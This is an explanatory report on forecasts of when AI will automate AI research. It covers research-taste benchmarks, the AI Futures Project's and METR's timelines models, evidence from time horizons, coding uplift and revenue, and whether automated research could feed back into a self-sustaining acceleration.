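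Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably encountered the human paper in their training data but still fell short of its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. The difficulty therefore lay both in having the idea and in pursuing it through a series of discouraging results, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also struggled to do.

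AI agents given a score to optimise don't necessarily produce new ideas. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The better models chose their experiments more wisely and read noisy results more carefully, but every successful technique resembled something already in the literature. METR (2026) looked for signs of faster discovery in the public records of seven optimisation problems, including image recognition, file compression and the chess program Stockfish. As of August 2026 it had found no clear acceleration, even in the two records to which AI had contributed.

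### Research taste

The AI Futures Project distinguishes a Superhuman AI Researcher from an Automated Coder by research taste. Taste covers several skills, and AI is better at some of them than others.

One required ability is choosing the next step in an investigation. Anthropic searched its researchers' coding sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked each to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

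Favaro and Clark acknowledge that this isn't a fair contest, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice could have been better. A score of 51% means Opus 4.5 was only about as good as a researcher making a known mistake. The improvement over five months is more informative than either figure, although a judge from the same family of models may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

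AI may already be ahead at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark publicised by P-Zero Research, tested 20 models on eight tasks typical of research at leading AI companies. The model under test designs experiments and interprets their results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, implements them. This prevents strong programming from being mistaken for good taste. Each run is limited to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours of real time, whichever comes first.

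Sherburn measures taste by how much experiment compute it saves, so a model that reaches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's taste. The human baseline was the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times that baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

How fast taste is improving depends on the measure. Measured by compute saved, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by final score, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no change of pace. The measures may differ because progress on a task usually slows towards the end, so a slightly better score can mean a large saving in compute. A forecaster who extrapolates the first trend will expect superhuman taste much sooner than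 one who extrapolates the second.

The TasteVal result seems to contradict the grading of the rejected papers, in which one grader called the agent's experimental choices "bizarre". Part of the difference may be that Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, which wrote those papers. TasteVal also supplies the research problem and a score, whereas the agents in the other study had to decide what would count as an answer.

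Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on a score, and the benchmark includes only judgements they felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

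In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar gap in political economy when they compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. If the same holds in AI research, choosing questions will be among the last parts of the job AI learns to do well.

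Favaro and Clark expect large gains even if Claude never learns good taste, because each researcher could spend most of the day setting directions for many agents. That would make the remaining people far more productive, but it would not automate AI research, since progress would suffer badly if they left. How badly depends on how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is improving a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the split. If the work is mostly improving known scores, AI could automate most AI research while lawyers and managers still had work that it couldn't do. If open-ended questions matter more, automating AI research will require the same long-term judgement as automating those professions.

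## What sets the date of AI research automation

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts the date of AI research automation in two stages. It estimates when AI will take over coding, and then how much longer AI will need to match the research taste of the best humans.

### How the model automates coding

The model starts from a company's computing power, its human staff and the amount by which AI already speeds up their work. The AI Futures Project projects computing power and staff year by year. It expects both to grow more slowly as chip production, energy, investment and recruitment reach their limits. For each point in time, the model repeats the same calculation:

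1. Multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. Read the share of coding tasks that AI can do from an S-shaped curve.
3. Add up human and AI work on each task, then combine the tasks into total coding labour with an elasticity of substitution of one third.
4. Take roughly the square root of coding labour, because doubling the number of coders working in parallel doesn't double the pace. Combine the result with experiment compute, at an elasticity just under 0.9, to get the rate of experiments.
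5. Multiply that rate by research taste to get research effort. Software efficiency S then grows at S′ = S^(1−β) × research effort, where β measures how much harder each further improvement is to find. The new S goes back into the first step.

If AI can do half of the coding tasks at negligible cost, human coders move to the other half, and total coding labour rises at most 2.8-fold. The square root of that is about 1.7, and the rate of experiments rises by even less because the company has no more chips than before. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, coding labour can rise about 32-fold, the square root of which is 5.6.

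These steps give a projection of effective compute over time. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a level that the forecaster has to choose, so the date depends heavily on that choice.

The predicted date also depends on how much AI is already helping with the research. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model assumed that AI was not yet speeding up AI research. The model therefore underestimated how much effective compute recent gains had required, and predicted later gains too early. The AI Futures Project dropped the assumption because it thinks AI's help is no longer negligible.

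### How the model automates research taste

Automated coding lets a company run more experiments, while better research taste lets it make more progress from each one. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1, and the 99.9th percentile was originally set at 3.7. AI moves up this scale as effective compute grows, and it replaces the researchers it surpasses. The company's taste is the average across the remaining human researchers and the AI ones. This average rises slowly while AI surpasses only the weakest researchers, and much faster once AI passes the middle of the range. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher.

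The length of the stage depends partly on how much automated coding speeds up research when chips are scarce. The model's 90% range for the speedup from unlimited coders is 2-fold to 201-fold. The stage's length also depends on how good AI's research taste is when the Automated Coder arrives and how quickly that taste improves.

The three forecasters who set the model's parameters in August 2026 chose different rates of improvement. In the model's units, Eli Lifland chose 2.3, Brendan Halstead 2.69 and Daniel Kokotajlo 3. Lifland had raised his figure from 2.1 after seeing early results from the group behind the TasteVal benchmark. Halstead also took those results as a sign that AI would match human coders sooner, although the model doesn't use taste to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive.

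### Why the 2025 revision gave later dates

The AI Futures Project published this model in December 2025 to replace the one behind *AI 2027*. The older model forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that would be as productive as an AI company with 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best coder and working 30 times as fast.

With median settings, the older model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, or in September 2028 if time horizons grew at a steady exponential rate. The new model gave December 2031, which is three and a quarter to five years later. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly like this:

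| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it takes over coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

The largest delay comes partly from diminishing returns, which the older model did not properly include. In that model, AI that permanently doubled research effort would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. In the new formula, doubling research effort that was already growing exponentially eventually makes software efficiency 2^(1/β) times higher than it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate. With β at 0.5, the gain is fourfold, which is a one-off lead of about ten months if software efficiency normally grows fivefold a year.

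The older model also overestimated how much weak AI would speed up research. It assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder in effective compute would provide half of the final speedup, with both measured on logarithmic scales. If the superhuman coder sped up research 100-fold, the halfway AI would speed it up tenfold. A bug caused about half of the overestimate, and the forecasters removed the rest by choosing a more cautious curve. They say their views changed more because of such corrections than because of new evidence about AI.

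### Setting the level with time horizons

The December model based the Automated Coder's capability level on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives AI the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The AI Futures Project uses the stricter 80% horizon, guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and extrapolates the trend to that point.

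Nobody knows how long that horizon must be. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. It's also unclear whether each doubling will take as long as the last. An AI that outperformed humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. The forecasters therefore prefer a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling is easier than the one before. Going from 100 years to 1,000 probably takes less new skill than going from one day to ten.

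The table shows how much these two choices matter. It uses invented numbers, with the horizon now at 20 working hours and the next doubling taking four months.

| Each doubling takes | Time to a horizon of one working year | Time to a horizon of 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 20 months | 30 months |
| The same time | 27 months | 53 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 35 months | 102 months |

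In the top row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so no requirement, however high, can delay the date beyond that point. In the bottom row, the date depends heavily on the requirement.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports the same sensitivity in the real model. Changing only the setting that governs whether doublings get easier or harder could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to determine this setting. Kokotajlo had found a smaller effect. With his other settings unchanged, a plain exponential moved the predicted date five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030.

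Forecasters also revise their inputs with each new batch of models. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, that cut alone would bring his date forward by about six months. Together with new data, the changes brought both forecasters' dates for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year.

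### How good the time-horizon evidence is

The trend has since become steeper. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Longer horizons are harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less, so METR has to keep building longer tasks and paying people to attempt them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

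Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the easy stretch may overstate the pace beyond it. Outside that stretch, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so the analysis shows little sign so far that doublings get easier, as a superexponential trend requires.

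The measure probably overstates what AI can do in ordinary research. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer can score every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Kokotajlo suspects the opposite bias, because more skilled people seem to have done the longer tasks. Their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical programmer, and so understate the longest horizons.

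In company data, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is nine times as long, a gap of about three doublings, or 11 months at the latest pace. A forecaster could add 11 months to the date if real research always lagged by that much, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. At 80% success, the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

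METR has begun to test less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### Setting the level with coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the level, and it now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters also published a version with just three parameters. Without any help from AI, uplift is 1, so the part AI adds is uplift minus 1. If that part grows exponentially, the time left is:

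months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The part AI adds must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Each of the other rows below changes one of his numbers.

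| Present uplift | Required uplift | Doubling time | Doublings | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 months |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months |
| 2 | 20 | 8 months | 4.25 | 34 months |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 4.95 | 25 months |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 months |

The fourth row shows how this method deals with Kwa's criticism. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 (the full model's median) adds less than four months. In the invented time-horizon example, raising the requirement from one year to 100 added 26 months, even with steady exponential growth. The forecasters expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially as AI approaches the milestone, but they think this matters much less than it does for horizons.

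The AI Futures Project's method replaces a requirement that nobody can define with present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Estimates of present uplift range from 1.04 to 4, and the last two rows show that this range alone moves the date by two and a half years.

In the full model, the forecaster enters the present uplift and its doubling time. The model fits its automation curve to them and calculates the effective compute at which AI alone could do all the coding. A reader of the group's blog rightly objected that a speedup, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without people. If AI did 95% of coding tasks instantly and people did the rest, coding would be 20 times as fast, but it would still stop without the people. The model avoids this outcome because its coding curve passes 100%. An uplift of 20 therefore indicates an Automated Coder only if the last few tasks aren't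 much harder than the ones before them.

### How good the uplift evidence is

METR's study of developers found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

Anthropic's staff surveys give much higher figures. In September 2025, the median answer among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent was 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, the geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview was 4. AI's contribution, the amount above 1, rose 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the AI Futures Project adjusts the doubling time to 3.5 months.

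Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this needn't distort the doubling time. If they reported twice the true value of the part AI adds in both surveys, that part would still have grown 12-fold, but the present uplift would be 2.5 instead of 4. A change in the bias between surveys would affect the doubling time, and so might the changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers. Kokotajlo's five-month estimate allows for the view of colleagues who think uplift is growing more slowly than the surveys suggest.

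In an OpenAI survey, researchers considered a choice closer to the one that defines the Automated Coder. They said what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. To count as an Automated Coder, the agents would have to be worth giving up every software engineer. The choice was hypothetical, however, and the researchers' teams include people who do more than code.

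### Setting the level with revenue

The third method uses revenue as a measure of AI capability. The AI Futures Project relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses a company's annual revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, then uses the trend to find the matching index score.

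Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect a slowdown, and their median estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold would move the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, neither of which is strong evidence of coding ability.

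All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in the result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three. They acknowledge they may have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

### METR's model with eight parameters

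Kwa's model, published in February 2026, drops both time horizons and research taste. He regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires. Two equations remain:

- S′ = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)
- f = 1 ÷ [1 + (E ÷ CS)^v]

S is software efficiency, L human labour, C computing power and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. CS is effective compute, and E is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks AI can't do, which gives each of those tasks L ÷ (1 − f) of their labour. METR uses these settings:

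| Setting | Value or range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | The starting pace of software progress |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Tasks already automated, for an uplift of 1.33 to 2 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | How much extra effective compute further automation takes |
| α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | How much labour matters relative to compute |
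| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | The gain from increasing both together |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | How quickly improvements get harder to find |
| L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Human staff |
| C | Grows 2.6-fold yearly until 2029, then ever more slowly | Computing power |

The date depends heavily on v, as a rough calculation shows. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). Suppose it kept growing at that rate and AI could already do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026. AI would then be able to do 99% of them in three years (the start of 2029) if 1/v were 1.5, in 5.7 years if it were 2.85, and in 8.4 years (2034) if it were 4.2.

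In the simulations, automation speeds up research, while improvements get harder to find and the growth of staff and compute slows. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The date depends most on v and β. Labour's share has little effect because labour and compute both grow quickly, so research speeds up regardless of which matters more.

Kwa made the model deliberately conservative. It stops short of full automation, rules out superexponential growth, and assumes that rapid progress on one task can't make up for slow progress on another. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people slow it down. He built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test it against past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

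### The measurement at Anthropic

A direct measurement of AI's effect came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the company's own version of the capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

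Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold coding uplift. In Kwa's formula, research speeds up by the labour multiplier raised to the power α. If α is 0.2, near the middle of his range, staff who get 1.7 times as much done speed up research only 1.1-fold. A 1.7-fold speedup takes about 14 times as much labour, or about six times if α is 0.3.

Anthropic's staff reported multipliers of about that size. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Still, under the formula, a 12-fold gain in labour is compatible with a 1.7-fold gain in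 progress.

The AI Futures Project had not expected so large an effect. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, it had less than a 4% chance of appearing by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the measurement, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026 made the dates later, because AI's contribution then had to grow more slowly than in most of the simulations that matched only the November effect.

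This result depends on a measurement that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index covers tasks that are easy to score, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress only 1.24-fold. That would be within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

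## How automated AI research feeds back on itself

When AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and could speed up the research again. Part of this loop runs through software alone. Better algorithms give a company more capable AI researchers, or more of them on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress slows down, even when AI does all the research, if improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

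Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter test than a speedup. It requires AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but this doesn't settle whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because Anthropic was still adding staff and chips, and a single jump to a faster but steady pace could look the same over one year.

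### Progress with a fixed research effort

Diminishing returns are easiest to see with the feedback removed. If research effort stays at 1, the AI Futures Project's formula for software efficiency S becomes:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). If β is zero, the growth rate is always 1 and S grows exponentially. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as S rises, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If β is below zero, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and S reaches infinity in finite time. Each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The table starts with S at 1 and uses an arbitrary unit of time.

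| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | Infinite at time 2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | In proportion to the square of time |

In practice β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress would not accelerate if research effort stayed the same.

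### Adding AI labour

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how automation can reverse this result. He starts from the standard economic model of research:

dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Once AI does all the research, L equals C × S, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of researchers the same chips can run. Substituting this into the equation gives:

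dS/dt = δ × C^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

With the chips fixed, growth now accelerates whenever λ ÷ β is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is below 1, doubling the AI workforce produces less than one doubling of efficiency, so the workforce's next doubling takes longer.

When returns are only slightly above 1, progress accelerates gradually. The next table assumes that no work is duplicated (λ = 1) and that the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

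| Returns to research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 74 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

The returns can also change over time. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, compares the loop to human population growth. More people produced more food and more ideas about farming, and the population's doubling time fell from about 1,100 years at the start of the common era to 40 after 1960. Forethought expects the returns in any such process to fall below 1 eventually, for instance near a physical limit, so growth follows an S-shaped curve and accelerates for only part of it.

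Ord points out that these equations describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, while the intelligence of each AI stays the same. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its research to make each AI more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate the returns from history by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, the returns are ln(3) ÷ ln(2), or about 1.6. Forethought lists four estimates that Epoch AI made in this way:

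| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition models on ImageNet | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |

Only the ImageNet figure comes from training modern AI models. All four figures measure reductions in the computing power needed for a given result and leave out the value of software that can do something new. Including that value raises the estimate, while accounting for scarce experiment compute lowers it. With both adjustments, one Forethought analysis estimates 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and another gives a range of 0.5 to 2. The note estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone would accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

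Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, the feedback from automated research would overcome diminishing returns. Progress would also jump at the start, because a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If the feedback loop accelerated, it could produce much more advanced AI within months on the same chips.

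*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI's efficiency and capability separately, so it has two returns to research, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency return measures how fast AI labour becomes more plentiful, and the capability return measures how fast tasks that only humans can do stop holding back research. If only efficiency improves, vast numbers of AI researchers wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

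The paper's central estimates are 3.45 for the capability return (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the efficiency return (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The loop accelerated in 49% of the paper's simulations. This result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The loop accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The paper does not model limits on experiment compute or training compute, so 49% is probably too high if those limits matter much.

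### The three-term condition

Ord's equations assume that twice the software efficiency means twice the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that companies could measure. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

returns to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and count one point as one unit.

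For the returns to research, they use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research inputs also triple, since staff and chips have both grown about that fast. The returns are therefore ln(3) ÷ ln(3), or 1. For the last term, they use the historical relationship between training compute and index scores. A doubling of compute has added about 4.5 points, which makes the elasticity 6.5 (4.5 ÷ ln 2). The condition becomes:

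1 × 6.5 × research gain per point > 1

Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the earlier date, and for the later date they use the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. The gain per point is ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9%.

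At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points and raises research effort about 1.5-fold. With returns of 1, research effort would have to double to keep progress from slowing, so the loop did not sustain itself over this period.

### The weakest inputs

The gain per point is the least supported number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and they consider the fourfold speedup very likely an overestimate. Total research effort also rises by less than staff productivity. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's contribution to research effort matches that share, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4), and the gain per point falls to about 3%.

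Averaging over all 16 points can cause the opposite error and understate the recent gain. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity from 1 to 1.25 and the next eight raised it from 1.25 to 4. The recent gain would be ln(3.2) ÷ 8, or 14.5% per point, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

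The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table keeps their other numbers and changes only that rate, using estimates they cite.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Required gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
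| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain is enough. Research inputs may also have been growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs were growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, and algorithms still improved threefold, the required gain would be about 23%. The relationship between compute and capability is the best measured of the three terms, but it applies to algorithms only if better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way.

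### Experiment compute

If experiment compute is scarce, each gain in AI ability adds less to research as AI labour becomes abundant.

Suppose labour and experiment compute have an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, equal weights, and a starting value of 1. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour raises research output 2.4-fold, a hundred times as much raises it 3.7-fold, and unlimited labour raises it 2^(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about fivefold. A fivefold increase would still greatly speed up AI research. But once output is near that limit, more AI labour adds almost nothing, and diminishing returns slow progress again.

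The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, and at 0.8 it is already 16-fold. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that the best test would be for an AI company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. That would be expensive, so a company could instead ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

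Forethought replies that a company can run more experiments on the same chips, because better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency gains double both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers, neither input falls behind and the limit on progress keeps rising. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson concludes that there is a good chance compute limits won't slow the loop until its late stages.

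The reply works best if small experiments remain informative. If researchers must test ideas on models about as large as the ones they plan to release, experiments grow with the models and use up the compute savings. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. Lifland adds that companies with abundant AI labour could shift to research that depends less on experiments, a possibility that the AI Futures Project's model leaves out.

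### The taste-only test

Better research taste can speed up research beyond the limit of what additional labour can achieve, because it gets more from the experiments a company can already run. The AI Futures Project therefore uses its model to test whether improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate once AI does all the research, with no more chips or further improvement in coding.

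The feedback speeds up only if AI's research taste, meaning the value it gets from each experiment, improves faster than improvements get harder to find. In the median case of the December 2025 version, each doubling of effective compute raises taste by 0.248 doublings and the difficulty of finding improvements by 0.315 doublings. Each doubling of AI's overall boost to research therefore takes 2^(0.315 ÷ 0.248 − 1), or about 1.2 times, as long as the last.

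With median settings, the model therefore doesn't predict a taste-only acceleration, but a modest change in either number would reverse the result. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of them, each doubling took less than about 70% as long as the last, an acceleration at least as fast as in the model behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters estimated the improvement in taste from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures, so these percentages partly depend on a guess that research taste will improve the way other skills have.

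Failing the test doesn't rule out a fast takeoff in the model, because computing power keeps growing in the full simulations and better coding still helps somewhat. Acceleration is more common when automation arrives early, because the forecasters assume that coding and taste tend to improve quickly together. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerated faster than the *AI 2027* model did with its median settings.

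### Limits on parallel work

The equations assume that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two research teams that write the same paper produce only one idea, whereas twice as many factory workers can make twice as many goods. Additional researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

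Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify a change, make it and test it before starting on the next one. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, since parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them. A large staff of AI researchers must also avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results.

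The limit can rise over time. For example, software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets a project use more computing power at once. How the loop develops depends on how quickly such tools improve.

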